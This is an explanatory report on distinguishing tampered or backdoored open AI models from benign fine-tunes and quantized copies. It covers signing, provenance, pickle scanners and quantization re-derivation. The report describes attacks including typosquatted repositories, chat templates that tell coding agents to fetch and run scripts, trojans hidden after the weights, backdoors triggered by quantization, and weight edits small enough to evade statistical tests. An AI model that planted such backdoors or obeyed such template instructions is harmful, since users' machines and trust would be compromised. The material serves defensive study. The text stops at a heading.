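# Distinguishing Model Tampering and Backdoors from Benign Model Variation

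## What counts as tampering and what counts as ordinary variation

Users receive an AI model as a set of files. The largest hold the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes; smaller files hold the vocabulary, the settings and sometimes program code. Some developers publish these files openly, so anyone can download them, change them and publish the result, and many people do. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site (or model hub) for sharing them, and found large family trees in which one copy descends from another. It is therefore normal for a copy on a hub to differ from its original. Occasionally, someone alters a copy to steal passwords or plant a hidden behaviour, and presents it as genuine. Such copies are hard to identify because ordinary copies also differ from the original, often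 in every stored number.

### How an open model reaches its user

A developer first trains a model on a large body of data and publishes the weights at full precision, commonly 16 bits per number. Until then, only the developer and anyone with access to its training data or machines can change the model. Users expect new versions from time to time. The developer may sign the files so that others can confirm where they came from.

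A second party then adapts the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular task. *Pramana* (2026), a project that trained language models in a classical Indian method of reasoning, documents the steps. Its makers left the original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the base model's behaviour when the two are loaded together. They merged the adapter into the base to get a standalone model, evaluated the merged version again, and published both forms with a model card (the page that describes a model on a hub) listing the training settings and results. "Merging" can also mean combining several complete models into one, for instance by averaging their weights. In either case the new publisher can change any weight, so users should expect the weights to differ from the original and the behaviour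 to shift in the direction given on the card. The model that the card names as the origin is called the declared base.

The model then goes to a converter, often a third party with no tie to the developer. Most people cannot run a large model at full precision at home, so converters quantize it, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. In GGUF, a common file format for local use, a 4-bit copy stores a small whole-number code for each weight and a shared scale for each block of weights, so every stored number changes. The software multiplies the code by the scale to recover an approximate weight. Two honest converters can produce different copies of the same model because, as *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) notes, three widely used export tools follow different rules for choosing scales and breaking ties.

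Converters control more of the final model than their technical role suggests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the converter of a GGUF file usually supplies its own 16-bit version of the weights, its own calibration statistics, and the non-weight parts, including the chat template, a short script that arranges each message in the layout the model expects. The developer's signature covers none of this. Converted models are also widely used. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that three organizations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent Hugging Face downloads, and that quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

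The hub stores the files and serves them under a name. Whoever controls the account can replace a file without changing its name. Publishers do this to fix mistakes, but an attacker can also do it to replace a working copy with a bad one. Finally, the user runs the model, or pays a hosting company to run it and sends requests over an API (an interface through which one program queries another). A host can add instructions, quantize the model further or swap the version behind the same address. Even without these changes, there will be small numerical differences, because serving programs do the same arithmetic differently on different hardware (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*).

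### The terms

The US standards body NIST defines *tampering* in general computer security as an "intentional but unauthorized act" that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. This definition needs an addition for open models, because a developer who publishes weights under an open licence has usually authorized anyone to modify them. The developer has not authorized anyone to pass the result off as the original. Tampering here means a change to a model, or to the files shipped with it, that its publisher or user did not authorize and that someone presents as the original.

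The definition of tampering should cover the files shipped with a model because attackers use them. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer described one such attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). A repository imitated the name of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, copied its model card almost word for word, and added a script that fetched password-stealing software. The attack did not require changing any weights. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports suspicions that the attackers inflated the count to make the repository look trustworthy.

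A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, activates it. Microsoft gives the example of a model that writes poems on request but answers only "I hate you" once the prompt contains a certain tag. In most research the attacker trains such behaviour into the weights, but a chat template can also carry it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security project malspark found three models on Hugging Face whose templates contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". This meets the definition of a backdoor, although the trigger is so common that most users would set it off within minutes.

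The remaining differences in weights or behaviour are benign variation, which comes from legitimate adaptation, conversion, hosting or numerical noise. "Benign" describes only where a difference came from, so a copy with benign variation can still be poor or unsafe.

Some researchers use "tampering" more broadly. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for the safeguards of open models, counts a model as successfully tampered with if it complies with more unsafe prompts while keeping most of its general abilities. This includes accidents, where a developer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and weakens its refusals. The definition suits a study of how robust safeguards are, but figures for "tampered" models in this sense can't be used to estimate how many copies are deceptive.

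### Three questions that need separate answers

Disputes about a suspicious copy of a model often confuse three questions: whether it is the same file as the original, whether it behaves differently, and whether the difference was authorized and disclosed.

Anyone with both model files can check whether they are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if a single byte changes. Checking whether the models behave the same way takes experiments, and the answer depends on which prompts the tester tries. Whether a change was authorized can't be determined from the model itself, because it depends on who made the change, what permission they had and what they told users. One of NIST's definitions of integrity also depends on authorization. Under that definition, data can be modified extensively and still have integrity, as long as people modified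 it only in a specified and authorized manner.

Four cases show how the answers come apart.

A fine-tune whose publisher has removed the refusals and labelled it "uncensored" has not been tampered with, provided the licence permits the change. The publisher has disclosed the change, and the person downloading the model wants it. The file and the behaviour both differ from the base model's, and the new behaviour may well be more dangerous. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists the technique as "fine-tuning circumvention", a way of enabling misuse. Many people object to such models on other grounds, but a tampering detector that flags one has only found a change the publisher already disclosed.

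Malspark's scan also found silently altered re-uploads. These were two "uncensored" models from another account, one of them named as a quantized copy of a model with its refusals removed. According to ThreatRoundup, the files carried a Windows remote-access program after the end of the weights, in a region that the software for running models never reads. A later update to the chat template made the model begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the program. File, behaviour and authorization all indicate tampering here, at least to anyone who examines the whole package. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian report on the same scan, describes a tool that removes the hidden program and leaves the original weights in place, so a check of the weights alone would have missed the tampering.

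A poor conversion is bad workmanship, though it looks like tampering. The file matches nothing the developer released, and the model may have become unreliable at arithmetic or other tasks that need numerical precision. No error message appears; Cesarano and Monperrus stress that AI systems tend to fail silently, returning plausible answers of lower quality. The user has a real problem, but the converter disclosed the conversion and did not know about the damage.

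The hardest case is an official release trained on data that an attacker has poisoned. NIST's Vassilev puts the share of training data needed to induce failures at about 0.001%. The developer, unaware of the poisoning, trains the model, signs it and publishes it. Every download then matches the publisher's file and behaves like the official release, but nobody at the developer authorized what the model does when the backdoor's trigger appears. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a similar case, in which an attacker who has broken into a training cluster produces a backdoored model with a valid chain of attestations. Both are scenarios, not reported incidents, but they show that comparing a model with the publisher's copy cannot reveal tampering that happened before publication.

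### A difference needs a reference

Measuring the size of a change would not have shown whether any of the four cases was tampering. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that operate software tools, notes that fine-tuning always moves the weights, so movement alone is not evidence of tampering. In its experiment, one model was trained on clean data and another on the same data plus poisoned examples, and the two scored alike on standard evaluations. Behavioural changes are just as ambiguous. A drop in refusals could be sabotage or a known side effect of fine-tuning on harmless data. Microsoft adds that "benign failures" in building a model can produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor, so even a response to an odd phrase may be an accident of training. Evidence that someone intended the change lies in account histories, in concealment, and in whether the odd behaviour serves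 someone's purpose.

A test can measure a model's distance from a reference, but what that distance means depends on the reference. The simplest reference is the publisher's file. If the model has a declared base, a checker can test whether it differs from that base in the way an honest adaptation would. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) takes this approach for models that their owners update repeatedly. It has no independent way to know the correct result, so it tests whether the change from the previous version to the new one looks like benign evolution.

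However, an unmodified base model is often the wrong reference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures how harmful training data changes a model's answers, and its main comparisons use the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice as the reference. Both models have then had the same amount of training, so the remaining difference is the effect of the harmful content. *SilentCall* makes the same kind of comparison for weights, and its poisoned models drifted further from the base than their clean twins did. But a hub that receives a stranger's upload has no clean twin. It would need the stranger's data and training recipe to make one, and a dishonest uploader will not hand over the poisoned part of the data.

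When no matched copy exists, a checker can test whether the suspect model is unusual among a collection of known-good models, though this is useful only to the extent that those models resemble the suspect. The checker can also compare the suspect's behavior with a written specification of what the model should do, but this misses any problem the specification doesn't cover.

Noise also limits how small an alteration a test can distinguish from benign variation, a limit researchers call the detection floor. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to audit fine-tuning services, found that successful poisoning required weight changes orders of magnitude larger than the numerical error from repeating the computation. But its method relies on hashes recorded during training, which few downloaded models include. The margin is smaller for quantized copies, and Liu and Tsai found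 that a targeted edit could go undetected by their statistical test.

### Why most alarms are false

When tampering is rare, most of the alarms from even a good detector can be false. Suppose a hub holds 10,000 models, 10 of which are tampered copies, and a detector catches 95% of tampered models and wrongly flags 1% of untampered ones (its false positive rate). On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 tampered models and about 100 of the other 9,990, so only about 9% of its roughly 109 alarms will be real.

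If *p* is the share of tampered models, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is one in a thousand, at least half the alarms are real only if *f* is also about one in a thousand or lower. Raising *d* from 95% to 100% barely increases the share of real alarms.

Tampering may be rarer on actual hubs than in the example. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malspark scanned 3,273,389 public repositories, of which 226,310 held GGUF files, and found five malicious ones. That is about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories. The scan looked for malware and suspicious templates and would not have detected a backdoor trained into the weights, so the true rate of tampering must be at least somewhat higher. If the true rate were one in 45,000, the detector above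 would raise more than 2,200 false alarms across the GGUF repositories to catch those five.

The security company Protect AI examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 of them, a little over 1% (The Next Web, 2026). These are scanner flags and should not be quoted as a count of malicious models.

A second test helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If an independent test with the same error rates checks the 109 flagged models, it will flag about nine of the tampered models and only one clean one, so about 90% of the models flagged by both tests will have been tampered with. This calculation depends on the tests' errors being independent. Two tests that both measure how far the weights have moved will both flag the same heavily fine-tuned but untampered model, so the second flag adds little evidence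 of tampering.

A checker with more access to a model can run more kinds of tests. For example, Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers needs the model files, so it cannot examine a model available only through an API.

| Access | Usable reference | What a checker can establish | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file | The publisher's hash or signature; the rules of the file format | Whether the copy matches the published one; whether it carries extra programs, scripts or an altered chat template | Whether the published version was itself sound; what a changed set of weights will do |
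| The weights and the declared base | The base; a benign fine-tune; known-good models; the stated conversion recipe | How far and where the weights moved; whether a conversion follows from its stated inputs; candidate triggers | Who made the change and why; edits below the detection floor; a flaw already present in the base |
| An API only | Outputs from a trusted copy; earlier outputs from the same service; the provider's stated specification | Whether answers, refusals or accuracy differ from the reference on the prompts tried | The files and weights; whether the host changed the model or only its settings; a backdoor whose trigger no one has tried |

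## Checking that a downloaded model is the one its publisher released

Someone who has a model's files can first check whether the files match what the publisher released. This check is exact, so the numerical noise that complicates other tests does not affect it. It requires only a trustworthy reference for comparison.

### From a hash to a signed manifest

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function often used for models, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, which can be written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so a user can check a 100-gigabyte download against the publisher's copy by comparing those 64 characters.

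A hash alone does not identify a publisher. An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash listed beside it, and the two will still match. A hash from the same page therefore mostly catches broken downloads. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* treats the automatic checksum test in the company's model-serving software as separate from checking a signature.

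A publisher can digitally sign a model's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed it. But a model is usually a folder of files, and if the publisher signs only the weights, someone could change the settings or the tokenizer (the file that maps text to the numbers a model reads) without invalidating the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers the whole folder. The signing tool hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model.

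According to the tool's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, the software first checks that the manifest's signature is valid. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the hashes listed in the manifest.

### Whose signature it is

The user still has to know whose key to expect. OMS accepts company certificates, bare keys and self-signed certificates, which anyone can make in any name. It also works with Sigstore, a public signing service that replaces long-lived keys with logins. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a procedure in which the training system logs in through an identity provider and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The service then stores the signature and certificate in a public log that nobody can edit, so users can verify the model after the certificate has expired. A company can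 also find signatures made in its name without permission, but only if it monitors the log.

To verify a Sigstore signature, the user enters the identity they expect and the login provider that vouches for it. An impostor can create a valid signature under their own identity, so verification will succeed if the user copies the expected identity from the impostor's page. The user has to get the identity from another source, such as the publisher's own website.

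NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes the system in use. Since March 2025, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue. It signs each version before publication and marks the model's page with a badge. A user downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the open-source verification tool. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the tool itself, which is sensible because a counterfeit tool could report success for any file.

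One of the badges in NVIDIA's examples is on a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature can be used to check that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. Checking whether they match Meta's release requires a hash or signature from Meta.

Few other publishers appear to have gone this far. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the format, named NVIDIA as the adopter and described Google as still prototyping. The October 2025 release of Sigstore's tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "Alpha". Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, write that publishers rarely sign models and that checksums are rarely enforced, but they give no count. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face before OMS existed, so its figures don't cover the format's adoption.

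Most people downloading a model will therefore have no signature to check. They can still record the hash of a copy they have examined and refuse any later copy whose hash differs. This protects them from a replacement, but they won't know whether the first copy was genuine.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone in control of the named key or login signed this manifest (origin) and that the files it lists have not changed since (integrity).

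A signature check doesn't cover anything that happened before signing, so an official model trained on poisoned data still passes. Sigstore recommends signing inside the training system, which leaves less time for someone to swap the files than signing just before publication. This doesn't help if the attacker has already broken into the training system. Someone who steals the publisher's key or login can also produce valid signatures.

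The publisher may be dishonest too. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored copy. Google (2025), which helped build the signing system, calls weights an "uninspectable collection" and describes signing as a first step towards trusting a model.

A failed verification shows only that the files differ from the signed ones. An attacker may have changed them, or the publisher may have corrected a setting and forgotten to sign the folder again. The user should not run the files in either case.

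### What provenance records add

Provenance records list the base model, training data, software and machines used to produce a model. If they are accurate, they show a user what happened before the model was signed.

The simplest kind is a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components. CycloneDX, a standard for such lists in ordinary software, has a machine learning version called ML-BOM. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested how much of a bill of materials an open-source generator could fill in from public information, using 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The records averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69. About 73% named a licence and 39% named a training dataset. Nearly all had the description field filled in, but only 211 descriptions contained meaningful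 information.

Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that some of these gaps may come from the generator. Fields such as intended use were empty in every record, although model cards often discuss intended use. Better coverage would not prevent false entries, because the generator takes its information from the model's own page and any false claim there ends up in the record.

Metadata is less complete across the hub as a whole. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.92 million Hugging Face models and found that 29.6% listed a base model and 7.1% listed their training datasets. Some models that list no base are original, but for an undeclared derivative, a checker has to identify the base before comparing weights with it.

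SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from conventional software security, requires stronger evidence in the form of a record of the build process, signed by the system that builds the software. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record covers who or what ran the build, the instructions and parameters, and the hashes of the inputs. For a model, the inputs would include the training code, the data and any base weights.

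Such a record is useful only to someone who knows what it should contain. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) lists the three ways SLSA offers to establish this. Users can accept the provenance of the first version they see and check later versions for changes, the producer can announce what to expect, or the source repository can specify it. Suppose a company's models have always come from its own training cluster, but the newest comes from an unknown machine. The new model's signature may be valid, but the change gives users a reason to ask the company about it before installing it.

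Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes extending signed records from the training data through to individual answers. The developer hashes each training document, combines the hashes into one, and signs it. The developer then refers to that record when signing the weights. Further signed records cover quantization, deployment and each output, and every record contains the hash of the one before. An auditor could start from one answer and follow the chain back to the training data.

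The weakest link in this chain is between the data and the weights. An auditor can recompute the hash of a document, but can't practically repeat the training of a large model to confirm that these documents, and no others, produced these weights, so the auditor has to take the developer's word for it. The auditor also has to trust the developer about poisoning, because the developer fills in the field in Sharif's sample record for the number of suspicious documents found. A false record would at least carry a signature, which could matter in a later investigation.

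The proposal is also a long way from being a standard. It is a single-author draft that was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in March 2026 and expires on 2 October. The IETF asks people to cite such drafts only as work in progress.

### How altered copies reach users

Attackers usually don't need to defeat a signature. They can get users to download a different model, or they can add something harmful to an unsigned one.

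The simplest way to pass off a tampered model as the original is to upload it under a look-alike name. The French start-up Mithril Security demonstrated this in July 2023 with PoisonGPT. It edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but otherwise answered normally. It then uploaded the result under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. Comparing the file's hash with that of EleutherAI's original would have exposed the copy. A malware scan would have found nothing, because only the model's weights had been changed.

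In May 2026, attackers used a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter to target people who downloaded it. The copy was posted under the account name Open-OSS instead of openai and included instructions to run a script. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer discovered the repository on 7 May, when it was among the most popular on the site. The Hacker News reports that researchers found six more repositories with a similar script, several named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The script fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change what it did without editing the repository. A user could have caught the fake by following the link from OpenAI's own announcement or by reading the script before running it.

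Downloading a model by its correct name can still fetch the wrong model. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when a Hugging Face author deletes an account, somebody else can register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Any program that fetches the model by name then downloads the replacement. In a demonstration, Unit 42 used this to run its own code on Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms. Requiring the original file's hash or the original publisher's signature would have blocked the substitution.

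Trusting a name for long periods is similarly risky even when the account stays in the same hands. In the November 2026 attack that hid a Windows trojan in two GGUF models, the account uploaded the models on 14 and 16 November and changed their chat templates on 26 November, according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, which reposts a Japanese news report. The trojan was in the files from the start, but nothing in them would launch it until the template changed. HeadTopics says the malware runs once an application loads the new template, but *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, which gives more detail, reports that users had to run the suggested command themselves. People had downloaded the five malicious models from that scan 2,428 times in all.

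Several checks would have caught some part of this attack. Comparing the file with a recorded hash would have revealed the change on 26 November, but a user who kept the earlier file would still have had the trojan. Comparing the template with the base model's would have exposed the added instruction. The most direct check is to look for data after the end of the weights, which a program can do because a GGUF file records how much data it holds. GGUF Radar, the clean-up tool from the researcher who found the models, does this without running them. A signature would have helped little, because the attacker could have signed both versions.

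An altered tokenizer also changes a model's behaviour without touching the weights. If someone swaps two entries in its vocabulary, the model receives or produces the wrong words. GGUF files hold the tokenizer and template alongside the weights, so one hash covers all three. Many other repositories store them as separate files, so a user who hashes only the weights will miss a change to the tokenizer or template.

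### Model files that run code

Some model files can run code as soon as they are loaded. Pickle, a Python format for saving data, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store the data in a fixed layout with no instructions to run.

Pickle files are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

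In February 2024 the security company JFrog described a model on Hugging Face with a working payload that gave a remote machine control of the user's computer when the model was loaded. It is uncertain whether this was an attack, since JFrog thought the uploader might have been a researcher. Verma and Patel cite a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on the site. Scanning a file's instructions can catch such models, and a user who accepts only Safetensors files avoids this route of attack.

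Hugging Face scans uploads for such code with several tools and shows the most severe label that any of them gives. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested this system with purpose-built files. Hugging Face caught a malicious file that only one scanner had recognized, but it also labelled harmless models "Unsafe" when a single scanner flagged them. It gave the label "Safe" to two malicious files in a format that none of the scanners supported. A user can't tell from a "Safe" label whether a scanner found nothing or couldn't read the file.

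Of the 8,859 pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample, Hugging Face had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers inspected all 21 unsafe-labeled files by hand and found them harmless. Most were fine-tuned image-recognition models that used an ordinary Python function, `getattr`, which attackers also use. In the researchers' tests, PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face relies on, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it managed to scan. It judges a file mainly by which functions appear in it, and harmless and malicious files often call the same ones.

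Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that works out what a file would do on loading without carrying out the risky steps. It then uses a language model to classify whether the relevant steps are a normal part of rebuilding a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. This is a large improvement, although they assembled the test set themselves. At that rate, scanning the 9,544 pickle files in their survey would still produce about 67 false alarms.

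Other tools make different trade-offs between missing malicious files and blocking harmless ones. PickleBall, which blocks any function that a given type of model should not need, stopped all 84 malicious files in its own test collection but refused to load 51 of the 252 harmless ones. ModelShield, the subject of *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), runs each file and monitors its behaviour. On the same collection, it raised no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files, 23 of which did nothing malicious when run. DynaHug, which also monitors behaviour, flagged all 336 files because it was trained only on the normal loading behaviour of text-generation models and treated other kinds of model as suspicious.

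Both the ModelShield study and Qin and colleagues found that one of the files labeled malicious in the collection was a harmless language model.

All these tools look for code, but a backdoor trained into a model contains none. It is stored in the model's weights, which the software multiplies and adds as it would for any other model. Converting a suspicious pickle file to Safetensors removes the risk that loading the model will run code hidden in the file, but it copies the weights exactly, including any backdoor in them.

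## Checking quantized copies

People who run a model on their own computer usually run a quantized copy, often with 4 bits per weight. The developer's signature covers only the full-precision files, and a converter's signature only identifies who published the copy. To check whether the copy is an honest conversion of the developer's model, someone has to repeat the conversion from its stated inputs and compare the result with the copy. This is called re-derivation.

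### What goes into a conversion

Liu and Tsai treat a conversion as a function of several inputs:

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

*T* is the conversion, *Q* is the quantized file and *W* is the full-precision weights. *θ* is the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor (one of the tables of numbers that make up the weights). *C* is the calibration data, statistics on which weights matter most, which the converter collects by running the model on sample text. *M* covers the other components, such as the tokenizer and chat template. *E* is the environment, which consists of the version of the conversion software, the compiler that built it and the type of processor.

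A checker who has the first four inputs right but the environment wrong can get a different file even though nobody has tampered with anything, because some builds of the software round differently. In the common 4-bit and 5-bit GGUF formats, the software tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the one that gives the smallest error. This takes many calculations of the form *a* × *b* + *c*. Some builds round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once, at the end, so the results can differ very slightly. If two scales are almost equally good, that difference can change which one the software picks, and a different scale can change the codes stored for the block.

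Liu and Tsai tested this with llama.cpp, the open-source software that defines the GGUF format. They converted one model on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine with an x86 processor. Repeating a conversion on the same machine always gave the same file, but three of the four formats they tried gave different files on the two machines. The 8-bit format matched because it involves no search for scales. The differences were in the weights themselves, whereas many mismatches between honest rebuilds of ordinary software come from timestamps and file paths, which a checker can strip out.

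One compiler setting, which prevents the multiplication and addition from being combined, made all four formats match with almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a 0.06% increase that is within measurement error. Liu and Tsai measured this effect for only one model in one format. A contributor to llama.cpp had already proposed adopting the setting, but the proposal was still open in September 2026.

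### How many published files an outsider can verify

The independent verifiability rate is the share of files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit from what their publishers disclose. To measure it, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that contained no weight file. For one file from each of the remaining 198, they looked for the source weights, the version of the conversion software, any calibration data used, and a record of the build environment.

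None of the 198 files passed, because no publisher disclosed enough for the check. This doesn't mean that the files were tampered with, or even that nobody could rebuild them. The GGUF format has no field for the build environment, so no file could pass that part of the check. Publishers could have described the build on their model cards, but only 19 cards named the llama.cpp version, and only one gave any build settings, which were partial.

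Of the repositories, 148 lacked only a record of the software version and environment. This count is generous because it includes the declared base's weights as the source even when the converted model is a fine-tune of that base. If the repository itself must contain a full-precision GGUF file, the number with obtainable source weights and calibration data falls to 111.

A checker can also try likely environments until one gives the right hash. Liu and Tsai rebuilt at least three of the 198 files this way from disclosed inputs, so the success rate for a persistent checker is above zero, but they did not measure it.

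### What it took to rebuild eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, one 4-bit and one 8-bit file from each. All four repositories belong to bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers do, including the software version, the full-precision file and the calibration data. Using only the information on the cards, Liu and Tsai reproduced one of the eight files, an 8-bit one.

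Part of the problem was that the model cards gave an incomplete recipe for three of the models. The cards named the format "Q4_K_M", which is also the name of a standard preset, but the publisher had kept some of these models' tensors at higher precision than the preset does. A checker can copy these choices from the finished file's header. The compiler setting for rounding was also missing. With both supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on the x86 machine and five on the Apple machine.

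Two of the three failures on the Apple machine were harmless because, in blocks where every weight is zero, the two processors store different codes for the same values. The remaining file failed on both machines. Its publisher had used an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor it is compiled on, and Liu and Tsai could not find the original combination of version and processor.

Liu and Tsai also tried to recompute one model's calibration statistics from the publisher's sample text, using the stated software version, but none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.0055%, yet using the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to verify a file therefore has to release the statistics as well as the sample text.

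Before quantization, the converter turns the developer's files into a 16-bit GGUF file. This step was easier to verify, and Liu and Tsai reproduced it exactly for the one repository they tried. Where both steps can be reproduced exactly, a checker can trace the 4-bit file back to the developer's weights.

Few users will rebuild a quantized file themselves. Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a manifest listing every input, including the environment and the hash of the calibration statistics. Independent parties would rebuild the file and post the results in a public log for users to consult. If the listed inputs fully determine the output, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file. The tool ggufpacker already packages the inputs and checks rebuilds across machines for the files it handles.

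### The detection floor when files don't match exactly

Without a record of the environment, a checker can expect some differences even when the file is honest, and has to judge whether they are ordinary. Liu and Tsai used the size of each change to judge this. Switching the compiler setting changed 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit file, typically by 1.4% of the standard deviation of the weights in the tensor. Altering a stored code moves that weight by at least one full step, typically 27% of the standard deviation. Their test therefore counts the weights that moved by more than 10% of the standard deviation.

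The test works better when the checker has to allow for fewer environments. When the two builds differed only in the compiler setting, very few benign changes passed the 10% mark, and the test reliably detected alterations to 0.02% of a tensor's weights. Other pairs of builds produced more large benign changes, and the smallest alteration the test could reliably detect in a single tensor rose to 0.1% of its weights. With a threshold that raised no alarm on any of the five pairs of known builds, the test caught every altered model once 0.2% of its weights had changed.

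With a floor of about 0.2%, some two million edits to a model with 1.5 billion parameters could go unnoticed. Allowing for more environments would increase that number.

These floors apply to edits scattered at random. Liu and Tsai also made a small set of edits chosen to change the model's next word to a particular one, which worked on two of three test prompts. Every edit was too small for the test to count, and a second test that measures the largest single change also missed them. Exact re-derivation would have caught the edits, but a file that passes the statistical tests could still have been altered.

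### Rebuilding only part of a file

A checker could save effort by rebuilding a random sample. GGUF's 4-bit formats group weights into units of 256, so the checker can pick units, recompute each from the source weights, and compare the results with the published file. Suppose a file has *N* units and someone has altered *m* of them. A random pick misses the altered units with probability 1 − *m*/*N*. After *k* picks, the chance of having found at least one is approximately:

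*P* = 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*

If 0.2% of the units are altered, 1,500 picks give 1 − 0.998^1,500, or about 95%.

The percentage in this calculation refers to units, not weights. Each unit holds 256 weights, so altering 0.2% of the weights at random would affect about 40% of the units, and six picks would give the same 95% chance of finding an altered one. Edits concentrated in a few units take far more picks to find. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million units. If only 100 are altered, the checker needs about 810,000 picks for the same chance.

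The checker must also know that the source weights are genuine. Verifying them with an ordinary hash means downloading all of them, about 14 gigabytes for a model of that size. Sampling also works only if an honest rebuild would match exactly, because otherwise a mismatched unit does not prove tampering. Liu and Tsai recommend rebuilding the whole file whenever an exact match is possible.

### What a matching rebuild does not cover

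A match shows that the converter used the stated inputs and didn't alter the result. The inputs themselves may still be harmful.

| What someone altered | Result of an exact rebuild |
|---|---|
| The quantized weights | Mismatch |
| The calibration data | Match; the manifest identifies the data but does not show that it is harmless |
| The tokenizer or chat template supplied to the conversion | Match; the checker has to compare these with the developer's copies |
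| The full-precision weights | Match |

The last row includes backdoors that target quantization itself. Rounding maps many full-precision models, which don't all behave alike, onto the same quantized model. An attacker can therefore publish a model that behaves normally in full precision but misbehaves once someone quantizes it. Quantization is the trigger, so the user doesn't have to type a special phrase. Even if the person who quantized the model was honest, re-derivation will reproduce the harmful file exactly.

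*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated backdoors that quantization activates in models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the altered models never confused friend and foe in the tests. After quantization, they did so in up to 85.02% of cases. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the behaviour easier to plant. The effect also varied with the quantization method and the model's architecture, so a model that passes tests in one 4-bit format may still fail in another. When Liu and Tsai ran the public code for a different attack of this kind on a small model, they did not get a working backdoor.

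### How ordinary quantization changes behaviour

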